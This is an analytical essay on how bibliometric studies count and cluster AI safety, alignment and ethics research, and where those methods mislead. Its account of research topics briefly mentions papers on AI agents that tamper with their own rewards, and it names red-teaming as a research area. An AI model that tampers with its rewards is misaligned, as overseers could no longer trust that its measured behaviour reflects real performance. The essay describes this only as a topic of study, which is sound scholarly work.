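### Trustworthy AI, and a reward-learning field that disappeared

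CSET rebuilt the map in August 2021, after Toner and Acharya had chosen their clusters but before they published their brief, so the clusters had changed by the time it came out. They listed the most similar new cluster for each old one and described the matches for their eight clusters as "fairly similar", but did not report how many papers each pair shared.

The new cluster numbers allow a comparison of their results with those of *Who Cares About Trust?* (Toney and Probasco, 2023), a second CSET study, on trustworthy AI research. Toney and Probasco took 13 terms, among them "safety", "fairness", "privacy" and "interpretability", from a framework by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. They found 322,209 AI papers from 2010 to 2021 with at least one of these terms in the title or abstract, or 14 percent of all AI papers. They then found 18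 clusters where such papers made up at least 25 percent of the total.

Six of the 18 were about adversarial attacks, including attempts to fool face and iris scanners. Others were about gender bias in language software, algorithmic fairness, explainable AI and the security of robots. Two were about privacy techniques. Federated learning trains a shared model without pooling everyone's data, and differential privacy adds noise so that nobody can pick out one person's record.

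Four of the 18 clusters are the nearest matches to clusters that Toner and Acharya had included, three on robustness and one on interpretability. Reward learning, the first study's third area, is missing from the second because NIST's list has no term for systems that learn their goals from people. The gap comes only from the change in search terms, but someone comparing the two lists could easily mistake it for a decline in reward-learning research between 2022 and 2023.

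A fifth, stranger match involves a cluster of 485 papers that Toner and Acharya had discarded because they could find no coherent theme in it. It included papers on negotiation, English classes and after-action reviews, and they judged 15 percent of it relevant to interpretability. Its nearest match on the rebuilt map, one of Toney and Probasco's 18 clusters, has key phrases about explaining the decisions of AI systems that learn by trial and error. New papers may account for part of the difference, but the rebuild probably also changed which papers were grouped together. If so, nobody could tell from the two versions whether a research community had newly formed or had already existed without appearing on the first map.

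Keyword shares are also an imperfect measure of relevance. Toner and Acharya judged 96 percent of their adversarial-examples cluster relevant by reading abstracts, but only 50 percent of the papers in its successor contain a NIST term, so many relevant papers evidently don't use the vocabulary. The share in the successor also rose from 25 percent to 57 percent as the cluster grew rapidly after about 2017. Its subject had always been adversarial attacks, so much of the rise probably came from authors adopting words such as "robustness". A yearly count of keyword papers would mix this change of wording with real growth.

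Toney and Probasco found AI papers mentioning reliability in 15,103 clusters, but those mentioning fairness in only 958. They suggested that reliability might be a widely accepted standard for AI systems, while fairness is a specialist subject. But wide use of a word is weak evidence that people agree on its meaning. Two engineers can both promise a reliable system and mean different things by it, and Toney and Probasco had found papers where "security" referred to food supplies.

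They also plotted the citations between the 18 clusters year by year, counting papers that contained a NIST term and drawing a line between any two clusters with more than four citations in a year. They took the density of lines as a sign that the clusters were strongly connected. Of everything in the two briefs, this comes closest to showing whether groups engage with each other. But five citations are very few for clusters with hundreds or thousands of papers, and a line doesn't show whether the citing papers used the other cluster's work or disputed it.

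### Counting articles instead of clusters

ETO's Research Almanac, a dashboard of statistics on English-language research, counts AI safety articles wherever they fall on the map. For this count, ETO defines AI safety research as work whose main aim is to make AI systems do their job in real use while causing as little unintended harm as possible. This includes robustness, explainability, alignment, bias, testing, human oversight and other topics.

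The Almanac's definition ordinarily leaves out research agendas and arguments about what fairness or ethics should mean. Articles that focus on public policy or mainly reframe a problem are also less likely to qualify. People often argue about a field's direction in these kinds of writing, so the Almanac is likely to count the experiments in a dispute but miss some of the argument about what they mean.

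ETO's staff labelled 2,806 articles by hand and used them to develop a classifier, a program that decides whether an article is about AI safety. When other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of the articles, the two sets of labels agreed 75 percent of the time. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, the classifier's precision was 73 percent, meaning that 73 of every 100 articles it tagged as safety really were. Its recall was 80 percent, so it caught 80 of every 100 true safety articles. If those rates held across the whole corpus, a count of 45,000 would correspond to

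45,000 × 0.731 ÷ 0.798 ≈ 41,000 true safety articles.

About 12,000 of the 45,000 would not belong, and about 8,000 others would be missing. These errors almost cancel, so the total would be nearly right, but the membership would be much less reliable.

Three editions of the Almanac have a published count for AI safety. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* gives the figures for the first, and ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* gives those for the second. For the third, ETO lists 11,829 articles with American authors, or 21 percent of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles overall.

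| Period | Safety articles | With American authors | With Chinese authors | With European authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | 12% | 19% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | 12% | 18% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 (implied) | 21% | 12% | no combined figure |

ETO put safety at about 2 percent of AI research in both of the first two editions. The third implies about 3 percent, based on a total of some 1.85 million AI articles inferred from the shares ETO gives for AI as a whole. ETO's definition of safety research is much broader than Toner and Acharya's, so these figures don't show that safety's share doubled or tripled after their estimate of under 1 percent. Readers can easily miss that breadth when others report the figures. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* led with the 2 percent figure in April 2024 and explained further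 down that the count went well beyond existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity.

The 30,000 articles in the first edition happen to be close to the size of the trustworthy-AI clusters. ETO's *Who cares about trust?* reported that the 18 clusters contained 29,858 articles from the previous five years. ETO rightly called this a very rough comparison, since two of the clusters are about privacy techniques and the Almanac's definition leaves out most such research.

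The growth ETO found, at least, does not depend on its methods. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, an independent count posted on LessWrong in 2026, used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences since 2019. It defined safety more narrowly than ETO, putting fairness and general reliability in separate categories. Safety's share of papers rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026. Adversarial robustness was the largest area in the early years, but interpretability overtook it in 2023. The same model applied the same instructions to every year, so a change of method cannot explain the rise, but a model given today's categories may overlook older papers that used different terms.

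### Why the American share fell by half

The American share of safety articles was 40, 30 and 21 percent in successive editions. Part of this decline is probably real, because in the third edition, which uses the same version of the data for all years, American output grew by 66 percent between 2019 and 2024 while Chinese output grew by 365 percent. The ratio of American to Chinese articles therefore fell by about 64 percent over that period (1.66 ÷ 4.65 ≈ 0.36).

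But the raw counts cannot all be right. Thirty percent of 45,000 is about 13,500 American articles for 2018–2023, while the next edition gives 11,829 for 2019–2024. The second period only drops 2018 and adds 2024, so American researchers would have had to publish about 1,700 fewer safety articles in 2024 than in 2018. That is not believable when their output rose by two-thirds from 2019 to 2024, so ETO must have counted differently in the two editions.

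ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes what changed in its corpus in 2025. ETO had relied mainly on outside suppliers to identify authors' institutions, and it replaced their data with output from its own software. This added more than 3.5 million country affiliations and corrected others, and ETO warned that some counts had fallen as a result. ETO also dropped Web of Science, a commercial database, which removed about 7 percent of the publications in the corpus. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* confirms that the third edition builds on these changes. In the second edition, Tsinghua University was the only non-American institution among the ten largest producers of safety articles. In the third edition, the Chinese Academy of Sciences ranks third and the Technical University of Munich ninth. These are large changes given that the period covered shifted by only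 one year.

By a rough calculation, about four points of the last drop, from 30 to 21 percent, reflect change in the field and about five reflect ETO's revisions. If American output grew in equal steps, the third edition implies about 1,500 American articles in 2019 and 2,500 in 2024. Dropping 2018, which had at most 1,500, and adding 2024 should then have raised the American count from 13,500 to at least 14,500, or 26 percent of the 56,000 total. The four-to-five split is only approximate, because the revisions also affected the total.

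The earlier drop in the US share, from 40 to 30 percent, is harder to explain. China's share did not change and Europe's fell by one point, so neither accounts for it. Other countries may have gained some of the difference. The rest probably went to articles with no known country, which ETO counts in its totals but cannot assign to a country. Such articles seem to be common. In the third edition, the shares of the ten leading countries add up to only 57 percent for AI safety and 69 percent for AI as a whole, even though an article with authors in two countries counts twice. If a larger proportion of articles had no known country, every country's share would shrink even if none published less.

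ETO's commentary suggests there was another revision. Among the most cited safety articles, the American share fell from 58 percent in the first edition to 44 percent in the second, while the European share rose from 15 to 17 percent. Yet ETO wrote that American authors had dropped only "a couple percentage points" relative to Europeans, and that even this might not be meaningful. ETO may have been comparing the new figures with a recalculated version of the old ones. If so, most of the drop between the published figures came from the recalculation.

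The classifier is a less likely but still possible cause. ETO has not listed a new safety classifier in its change log. But an article counts as AI safety only if a separate program has also tagged it as AI, and ETO has rebuilt that program on a different language model since first describing it.

The changes to the corpus affected all AI research, so the American share of all AI articles offers a partial check. That share was 18 percent for 2017–2022, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*, and ETO now gives 14 percent for 2019–2024. If the American share of safety articles had fallen in the same proportion, it would have gone from 40 to about 31 percent, not 21. So something specific to safety research also contributed to the drop. It could be an influx of researchers from other countries or poorer affiliation records for safety articles, and the published figures are not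 enough to separate the two. Comparisons between countries are much more reliable within one edition than across several.

### Language models on the current map

By 2026 language models were no longer marginal on the map. ETO's *Hot research topics in AI and cybersecurity* found 84 clusters on it that were relevant to both subjects. Eight of these had at least 1,000 articles from the past five years and had grown faster than 90 percent of all clusters. The fastest-growing was "Security and Safety of Language Models", whose growth rating of 99.97 put it among the 50 fastest-growing clusters in all of science.

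Language may have grown from a neglected topic into the field's dominant one since Toner and Acharya left out 548 language papers, but comparing those papers with the new cluster can't establish this. The map had more than 120,000 clusters when Toney and Probasco used it in 2023, 86,000 a year later and nearly 92,000 after the 2025 rebuild, so the old language cluster has probably been reorganised at least twice since. The new cluster's papers may come from several old clusters. Many of them are also too recent to have helped define the cluster, if ETO applies its age rule as written.

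The title covers both people who try to break into language models and people who worry about what the models will do unprompted, and these groups may have little to do with each other. A growth rating cannot show which group is growing, or whether either reads the other's work.

A researcher could follow a dispute across rebuilds of the map by making a fixed list of its papers and checking which cluster each one is assigned to in every version. Only the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) and CSET can currently do this, because the public map has no search for individual papers and ETO does not release the dataset that assigns articles to clusters, which contains licensed material.

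## What do text-based maps of alignment research show?

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) based the map in *Understanding AI alignment research* on the Alignment Research Dataset, which they also released. The dataset held about 54 million words from forum posts, preprints, blogs, books, newsletters, wikis and transcripts of talks, but for the map they used only 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 papers from arXiv, the main preprint server for computer science. They gathered the posts in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, so the map shows alignment research before chatbots became its main subject.

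The embedding model SPECTER turned each text into 768 numbers, which k-means used to sort the texts into five clusters. Many Forum posts have no abstract, so Kirchner and colleagues gave SPECTER the first two to five paragraphs instead.

| Cluster | Subject | Documents | Most frequent authors | Usual venue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment, usually trained by trial and error | 567 | Levine (55), Abbeel (34), Dragan (29) | arXiv |
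| Alignment foundations | Formal concepts for reasoning about present and future AI | 988 | Armstrong (154), Garrabrant (95), Demski (94) | Alignment Forum |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | 593 | Steinhardt (20), Hendrycks (17), Hubinger (14) | arXiv |
| AI governance | Political, economic, military and ethical sides of the transition to advanced AI | 383 | Kokotajlo (21), Dafoe (19), Worley (11) | Alignment Forum |
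| Value alignment | Finding out what people want and keeping AI from acting against it | 670 | Armstrong (54), Byrnes (32), Christiano (29) | Alignment Forum |

The cluster sizes add up to 3,201, but the two sources together have only 2,845 documents. K-means puts each document in exactly one cluster, so the totals should match, and Kirchner and colleagues do not explain the extra 356. They collected the Forum posts twice, on 21 March for the analysis and on 4 June for the published dataset, and the two sets of figures may come from different versions. That would explain only part of the gap. They put the growth of the literature at a little over 400 articles a year, and at that pace the Forum would have gained roughly 80 to 100 posts in the eleven weeks between the two dates. The cluster sizes are therefore best treated as approximate.

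### How the clusters got their names

K-means returns numbered clusters without names. To name them, Kirchner and colleagues looked at who had written the most in each one. They found that different researchers dominated different clusters, and they based the labels in the table on this. They called the labels "putative", then checked them against the most common words in each cluster and found a good match.

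SPECTER's input did not include authors' names, so the concentration of authors within clusters is evidence that the clusters reflect something about people's work. The five most frequent authors in alignment foundations wrote up to 444 of its 988 documents (45 percent), while the top five in tool alignment wrote at most 13 percent of that cluster's documents. When so few people write so much of a cluster, their habits of phrasing, as well as their subject, may explain why the documents are grouped together.

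Kirchner and colleagues measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income:

G = sum over all pairs of authors of |xᵢ − xⱼ| ÷ (2n²x̄)

Here xᵢ is the number of articles by author i, n is the number of authors and x̄ is the average number of articles per author. The sum counts each pair of authors twice. G is 0 if everyone writes the same number of articles, and it approaches 1 as one person writes nearly all of them. For three authors with one, one and four articles, G is 12 ÷ 36, or about 0.33.

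Cluster names also affect how readers interpret the map. In their appendix, Kirchner and colleagues call the first cluster "reinforcement learning" instead of "agent alignment", and the third "language modeling" instead of "tool alignment". The name "agent alignment" suggests that the first cluster's 567 documents are about keeping autonomous systems true to human goals, while "reinforcement learning" suggests a branch of ordinary machine learning. The cluster's two most frequent authors, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel, are best known for teaching robots. Toner and Acharya had the same difficulty with their reward-learning clusters, which also consisted largely of robotics research.

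Some of the distance between the theoretical and applied clusters could also come from differences in format between venues. Two of the clusters consist mostly of arXiv papers and three mostly of Forum posts. An academic abstract summarises results in a standard form, while a post may open with an anecdote or a question to other readers.

Kirchner and colleagues described their clustering as unbiased, but acknowledged that their choice of five clusters, made by the rule of thumb described earlier, is partly subjective. They also warned that similar wording within a cluster does not imply a shared method or research agenda. For the study of disputes, this warning matters more than the subjective choice, because it means a cluster can't be treated as a school of thought.

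### A fall in papers that never happened

The first version of the growth curve showed a steep drop in arXiv papers on alignment after 2019. Kirchner and colleagues were suspicious of the drop because the number of posts on the Alignment Forum kept rising. They had started from a bibliography that other people compiled in 2020 and had added later papers by hand, so they had probably missed many recent ones.

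To find the missing papers, they trained a classifier on embeddings to distinguish their 707 alignment papers on arXiv from 1,679 arXiv papers that those papers cited but that were not about alignment. They trained it on 80 percent of the papers and tested it on the rest, where it reached an AUC of 0.75. This means that, given a random paper from each group, the classifier scores the alignment paper higher 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

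They then scored every paper in arXiv's artificial intelligence section and kept those above 75 percent, a cutoff they chose after looking at the scores of Forum posts and reading some of the papers. This added 4,621 papers, more than six times the number they had collected by hand. With these included, the arXiv curve rose as fast as the Forum's.

Incomplete collection is a convincing explanation for the fall, but the corrected curve is not very reliable either. Suppose 500 of 10,000 papers are about alignment, and the cutoff catches half of them and lets through 5 percent of the others. It would admit 250 alignment papers and 475 irrelevant ones. Kirchner and colleagues did not report how many of the 4,621 papers were irrelevant. If the error rate stayed constant, the number of irrelevant papers admitted would have grown each year with AI research as a whole, making alignment research seem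 to grow faster than it did.

To check whether the new papers disrupted the clusters, the researchers redrew the two-dimensional map with both the original documents and the new papers. The original five groups still occupied separate regions. But the original documents kept their old cluster labels and the new papers appeared in grey, so the test didn't show whether k-means would find the same five groups in the larger collection.

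The first curve wrongly suggested that academic work on alignment had dropped off in 2020. Comparing it with the Forum data revealed the error, because those data came from a separate source with a complete record. This check isn't possible for a map made from a single bibliography.

### Why opponents land side by side

Text maps place documents by subject, so papers on opposite sides of a question can appear close together. This is easiest to see in methods that count words. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), a study of 497 alignment papers, groups abstracts by their words and two-word phrases, after deleting common English words that carry little information about a topic. It uses the settings of scikit-learn, a popular software library, whose standard list of such words includes "not".

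Take three sentences:

1. Testing is a reliable method of control.
2. Testing is not a reliable method of control.
3. Monitoring is not a reliable method of defence.

After the deletions, both sentences about testing become "testing reliable method control". Cosine similarity, a common measure, divides the number of shared words by the square root of the product of the two word counts, if no word repeats. The sentences about testing contradict each other, but they score 4 ÷ √(4 × 4), or 1, the highest possible value. The two pessimistic sentences share only "reliable" and "method", so they score 0.5. Keeping "not" and the other common words would change the scores to about 0.94 and 0.75, but the contradictory pair would still score higher.

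SPECTER takes word order into account and can register a negation. But its developers trained it to place papers near those they cite, and critics normally cite the papers they attack, so it may place a critique near its target. Rebuttals also tend to open by restating the claim they reject. Kirchner and colleagues used only the first few paragraphs of many posts, so the text they gave SPECTER may have included the claim but not the author's rejection of it.

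A text-based map can place work that disagrees closer together than work that agrees. For example, one post might propose a way for a machine to learn what people value by watching what they do, and another might argue that no such method can work because people's behaviour fits too many different sets of values. Both would probably land in the value alignment cluster, perhaps right next to each other. A robotics paper that reached the same conclusion as the second post, but from experiments, would be more likely to land in the agent alignment cluster.

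People may also use the same word for different aims. The annotators for *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* labelled each paper by what AI was supposed to be aligned with, and marked 69 papers "underspecified" because the target was unclear. Two such papers could use similar wording and still be about different goals.

In the odds calculation described earlier, a trace can't help tell two states apart if it is equally common in both. Nobody seems to have measured how often alignment papers that agree share a cluster, or how often papers that disagree do. The way these methods work suggests that the two rates would be close. If they are, a shared cluster is almost no evidence of whether two papers' authors agree.

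### What later maps count as safety

Later studies have covered more papers, but they start from different definitions of the field. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed mainly peer-reviewed research. In November 2023 they searched the databases Web of Science and Scopus for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and found 2,666. They found another 117 by following references from 11 influential works. After screening, they kept 383 of the combined set.

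One study mapped the terms in papers' titles and abstracts by linking those that appeared together, and found four clusters. The largest was about people and society, including trust and accountability. The others were about safe reinforcement learning, supervised learning (training on labelled examples) and adversarial attacks. The study also sorted the papers into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, which covers systems that fail on messy or unusual data. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which included the papers on existential risk and on agents that tamper with their own rewards.

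Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety is a broad field that continues ordinary safety engineering and should not be identified with existential risk. Their review shows that much peer-reviewed safety work has nothing to do with human extinction. But a search for "robust" was bound to find many papers on noisy data, and they acknowledged leaving out the forums and most preprints. Kirchner and colleagues began with a bibliography of alignment research and a forum devoted to it. Foundations and governance, two clusters that are small or absent in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's later review, made up 43 percent of the resulting map. Each result partly reflects the researchers' initial assumptions about what belongs in the field.

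During screening, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also excluded papers whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI algorithms. This rule kept out irrelevant work, but it would probably also have excluded a paper arguing that worries about AI are misplaced.

Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, used a much simpler rule. They took 608 publications from Scopus with "AI safety" or "safe AI" in the title, abstract or keywords, and linked keywords that appeared together. After the general terms, the most common keyword was "reinforcement learning", with 66 papers. The map also had keyword groups on ethics and governance, on attacks and robustness, and on existential risk and superintelligence.

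The simple rule missed alignment research that used neither phrase and let in some strange items. The 20 most cited publications include a review of ways to estimate the state of aircraft batteries and a program that generates traffic scenarios. The list of common keywords counts "machine learning" and "machine-learning" separately and includes "article", presumably a label that Scopus added. A single author could also strongly affect the results in a corpus this small. Roman Yampolskiy wrote 25 of the publications, and his employer, the University of Louisville, tied with Oxford as the most productive institution, also with 25.

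The independent count posted on LessWrong, which covered the conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, found nine safety papers in 2019 and 999 in 2026, before that year's NeurIPS had taken place. Over the whole period it found 2,328, and the largest topics were:

| Topic | Safety papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 |
| Alignment training | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 286 |
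| Safeguards | 199 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks that people find hard to check) | 164 |

The same project looked for links to organisations, training programmes and funders that specialise in safety. Five of the nine papers from 2019 had such a link. Of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text was available, only 150 (16 percent) did. Nine papers are too few for a precise starting figure, and the search missed about a tenth of affiliations, but most of the growth still came from outside the specialist organisations. Many of the new authors may never have followed the older arguments on the forums, and a topic map would put their papers beside those of people who had followed them.

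Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences as part of a study of whether safety research deals with harm to Black people. A language model first sorted each paper into one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. It then checked the safety and ethics papers again and removed those in which safety or ethics was only a side note. This left 2,182 safety papers, of which 35 percent were on interpretability, again the largest topic.

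### How much the definition matters

Both language-model counts show safety research rising from 1.5 percent of papers to about 4 percent between 2023 and 2024. The counts agree partly because both used DeepSeek models and nearly the same four classes.

The two counts give opposite accounts of how the field's interests changed. In the LessWrong count, interpretability overtook adversarial robustness. In the count by Silva and Oduro, more than half of the safety papers in 2020 were about understanding models, and by 2025 most were about attacking or restraining them. The main reason is probably that the two studies classified research on fooling image-recognition systems differently. Silva and Oduro counted it as reliability, not safety, and so found only 127 papers on adversarial robustness at ten conferences, compared with 298 at three conferences in the LessWrong count. The early figures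 are also small, with 26 safety papers in 2020 in one count and 34 in the other.

Silva and Oduro's checks show that the definition matters much more than the model that applies it. A second language model, given the same instructions, agreed with the first for 98 percent of papers on whether to keep them as safety or ethics. Silva and Oduro then compared their results with those of Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), which used a broader definition. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, Silva and Oduro's model classed only 27 percent as safety, 31 percent as reliability and 32 percent as general machine learning. Agreement on ethics papers was much higher, at 81 percent.

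The five maps therefore give very different pictures of the same subjects:

| Map | Interpretability | Theory of agents | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | No cluster of its own | Largest cluster, 31% | Mostly in agent alignment, 18% |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Part of the second most common risk type | Part of the least common risk type | One of four term clusters |
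| Azmi and colleagues | Not among the 20 top keywords | Not among the 20 top keywords | Third most common keyword |
| LessWrong count | Largest topic, 28% | 1% | Not a category |
| Silva and Oduro | Largest topic, 35% | 2% | Not a category |

Some of the differences are due to dates, since interpretability grew quickly after 2022, and others to venues, since theorists mostly wrote on the Alignment Forum, which conference counts exclude. Reinforcement learning is missing from the last two rows because their lists sort papers by purpose, and reinforcement learning is a method used for several purposes.

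A shrinking share can also mislead, because the number of papers may not have fallen. In Silva and Oduro's data, agent foundations, the nearest equivalent of the old foundations cluster, fell from 17.6 percent of safety papers in 2020 (about six papers) to 0.6 percent in 2025 (about eight).

### Does any of these maps measure disagreement?

None of the five maps records whether authors agree. Azmi and colleagues came closest to claiming that theirs did, when they connected the strong links between "existential risk", "superintelligence" and "value alignment" with intense debates about long-term risk. Such debates exist, but the links show only that authors often list these keywords together, as they would if they all agreed. They also reported that governance studies form fairly isolated clusters with less than 10 percent cross-referencing. That would be evidence about how much researchers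 engage with work outside their cluster, but the paper describes no method for counting citations between clusters, so it is unclear what the figure measures.

A later study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), recorded papers' stances as well as their topics. It began with 3,555 papers on AI safety and AI ethics and selected 163 that engaged seriously with the other field or combined its concerns with their own. A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, read the full texts and labelled the risks and remedies that each paper discussed. The model was instructed to use the same label for a topic whatever side a paper took, and to note separately whether the paper endorsed, qualified, contested or merely described it.

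This can show where papers agree and disagree, which a topic map would hide. For example, a topic map would show papers on competition between AI developers as a single group about racing. Those papers largely agreed that racing undermines safety precautions, and disagreed mainly about whether developers and governments could make promises to cooperate credible and enforceable.

Of the 1,254 labels the model applied, 71 percent recorded a paper endorsing a risk or remedy, 26 percent recorded a paper qualifying one, and only 1.4 percent, or 17 cases, recorded a paper contesting one. This is surprisingly few, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had put 32 of the 163 papers in a category they called radical confrontation. At least 15 of those 32 were not labelled as contesting any risk or remedy. Some critics may attack the other field's priorities while accepting that its risks are real. The model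 may also have labelled some objections as qualifications, even though its instructions were to look for what papers argued against. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not compare these labels with human judgements, so the 1.4 percent is weak evidence that open disagreement is rare.

A stance towards a risk is different from a stance towards another researcher's answer. Two papers would get the same label if one contested a remedy as too weak and the other contested it as too strict. The study also leaves out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, although Forum posts made up three-quarters of the documents that Kirchner and colleagues set out to map.

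## Are safety and ethics researchers separate communities?

AI ethics research studies the harm that AI systems do to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions that nobody can appeal. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), it took shape in the mid-2010s, at about the same time as AI safety, and two of its conferences, FAccT and AIES, became prominent. People in both fields often describe a rift between them, so a map that can show fragmentation should show it here.

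In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller use a network of co-authors to look for a divide between safety and ethics researchers. They trace the divide to two arguments. Critics of safety research say that worry about unlikely catastrophes takes money, talent and attention away from harm that is already happening, much of it to marginalised groups. Critics of ethics research say that its calls for justice or inclusivity are too vague for an engineer to act on.

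### How Roytburg and Miller built their network

The study started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences, published between 2020 and 2025. It kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, and a language model then removed papers that were not mainly about either field. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

The keywords also determined each paper's label. A paper's score is the number of safety keywords it matches divided by the total number of keywords it matches. A paper that scores 1 is "pure" safety, one that scores 0 is "pure" ethics, and anything in between is mixed. Authors get a score from their papers in the same way. The author network includes only people with at least two papers, which leaves out 78 percent of authors.

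| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 (44.6%) | 2,959 (45.9%) | 609 (9.5%) |
| Authors with two or more papers | 1,233 (27.0%) | 1,003 (22.0%) | 2,328 (51.0%) |

Just over half of the people in the network have therefore used the vocabulary of both fields. This is some evidence against the idea of two separate communities, but the "mixed" category is broad enough to include someone with nineteen safety papers and one ethics paper.

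Roytburg and Miller's preprint defines the two groups by keywords whose meanings overlap. It lists "explainability" under safety and "transparency" under ethics, so a paper on telling loan applicants why a bank's software rejected them could get either label, depending on which word it used. The safety list also includes "testing" and "validation", which are common throughout research. In a trial on hand-labelled papers, the safety keywords matched 41 percent of the unrelated papers and the ethics keywords matched 56 percent. The language model was meant to remove such papers, but it did not change the labels of those that remained.

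### What does 83 percent homophily mean?

Roytburg and Miller's main result is that 83.1 percent of links in the author network join two authors on the same side, a measure called homophily. They give 73.5 percent for safety authors alone and 68.2 percent for ethics authors. It seems impossible for the overall figure to be higher than both of its parts.

Overall homophily is higher than either group's because each link between the fields counts against both groups but only once in the total. Suppose there are 100 links, of which 47 join two safety authors, 36 join two ethics authors and 17 cross between the fields. Safety authors take part in 64 links (47 + 17), so their homophily is 47/64, or 73 percent. Ethics authors take part in 53 (36 + 17), so theirs is 36/53, or 68 percent. The overall figure is 83/100, or 83 percent. Roytburg and Miller do not spell out this calculation, but it reproduces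 all ten of their published overall figures to within 0.1 points.

A homophily figure means little without a baseline. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025), a study of race and gender among computer scientists, compared the links it observed with random mixing and controlled for how many co-authors each person had. Roytburg and Miller made similar comparisons and report that their homophily is far above chance, but they don't give the chance level. It can be estimated from the reconstruction, in which safety authors hold about 55 percent of the link ends, so random links would join two people on the same side about 51 percent of the time (0.55² + 0.45²). The gap between 83 and 51 percent is large, and it equals the modularity of the division, Q, which is about 0.33.

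However, the method itself creates part of the gap. Each paper has only one label, so a pure safety author and a pure ethics author cannot have written one together. If the network contained only pure authors, homophily would be 100 percent no matter how researchers chose their collaborators. Every link between the two sides must involve a mixed author, and Roytburg and Miller must have assigned mixed authors to one side or the other to get their figures. So they are wrong to describe the 83 percent as collaborations between people "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics".

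The same problem affects mixed authors, because co-authors get their labels partly from the paper they share. If every paper were labeled by a coin toss, and every author had three papers and took the majority label, two people who shared one paper would end up on the same side 62.5 percent of the time. Shuffling the authors' labels, as Roytburg and Miller did, would give a baseline of 50 percent and make the coin tosses look like a preference for co-authors on the same side. A fairer test would shuffle the papers' labels and then recalculate the authors' labels.

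Their second network avoids this circularity. It links papers that share an author, and it labels each paper by its words, not its links. Homophily there is 71.2 percent, against about 52 percent by chance, and Q falls to about 0.19. Roytburg and Miller attribute the lower figure to a small number of authors who connect the fields by working in both. That may be right, but the circularity in the author network would also make the fields look more separate there. The paper network is therefore safer evidence, and it shows a real but moderate separation, with about 29 percent of links crossing between the fields.

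### Bridges and distances

Two authors who have never worked together may be connected through a shared co-author or a longer chain of co-authors. Roytburg and Miller found the shortest chains between safety and ethics authors and counted how many ran through the best-connected people. They compared the result with two kinds of random network. One keeps all the links but assigns the safety and ethics labels at random. The other keeps each author's number of links but randomly changes which authors they connect to.

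| Share of shortest cross-group paths that pass through | Observed | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| The top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

The top 1 percent of authors, about 46 people, carry 58 percent of the connections between safety and ethics, but they would still carry 52.9 percent if the labels were shuffled. A few prolific people sit between almost any two groups one could pick from this network. The part specific to safety and ethics is about five percentage points for the top 1 percent of authors and less than two for the top 5 percent. Both differences are statistically significant but small.

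Roytburg and Miller also removed the best-connected authors to test how fragile the links between the fields were. After 100 removals, the share of paths through the top 1 percent fell to zero, which they took as a sign that exchange between the fields depends critically on a few individuals. But the share also fell to zero in both random networks, most likely because the removals had by then taken out all 46 or so of those people. They also write that connectivity fell much faster in the real network than in the random ones, but in their table the share for the top 5 percent fell more slowly in the real network. After 200 removals, it was down 37 percentage points there, compared with 39 in the network with shuffled labels and 59 in the one with rewired links.

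The distances between authors are more informative. Roytburg and Miller's preprint gives the share of pairs that a chain of a given length can connect:

| Maximum steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Within three steps, pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author are the least likely to be connected. Within five, an ethics author is slightly more likely to reach a random safety author than another ethics author. Within seven, cross-group pairs no longer differ statistically significantly from the average for the two groups. The separation is therefore mainly among close collaborators, and the ethics authors are not a tight community.

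Roytburg and Miller emphasise that 16.9 percent of cross-group pairs connect within five steps, compared with 21.5 percent when labels are shuffled. The shuffled figure is surprisingly high, because shuffling should give cross-group pairs the average rate for all pairs, which is about 18 or 19 percent in the table if the two groups are of similar size. Perhaps the shuffle also assigned group labels to mixed authors, who probably have more co-authors. If so, some of the 4.6-point gap would reflect how well connected mixed authors are, and the fields would be closer than they look.

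### Three situations with the same network

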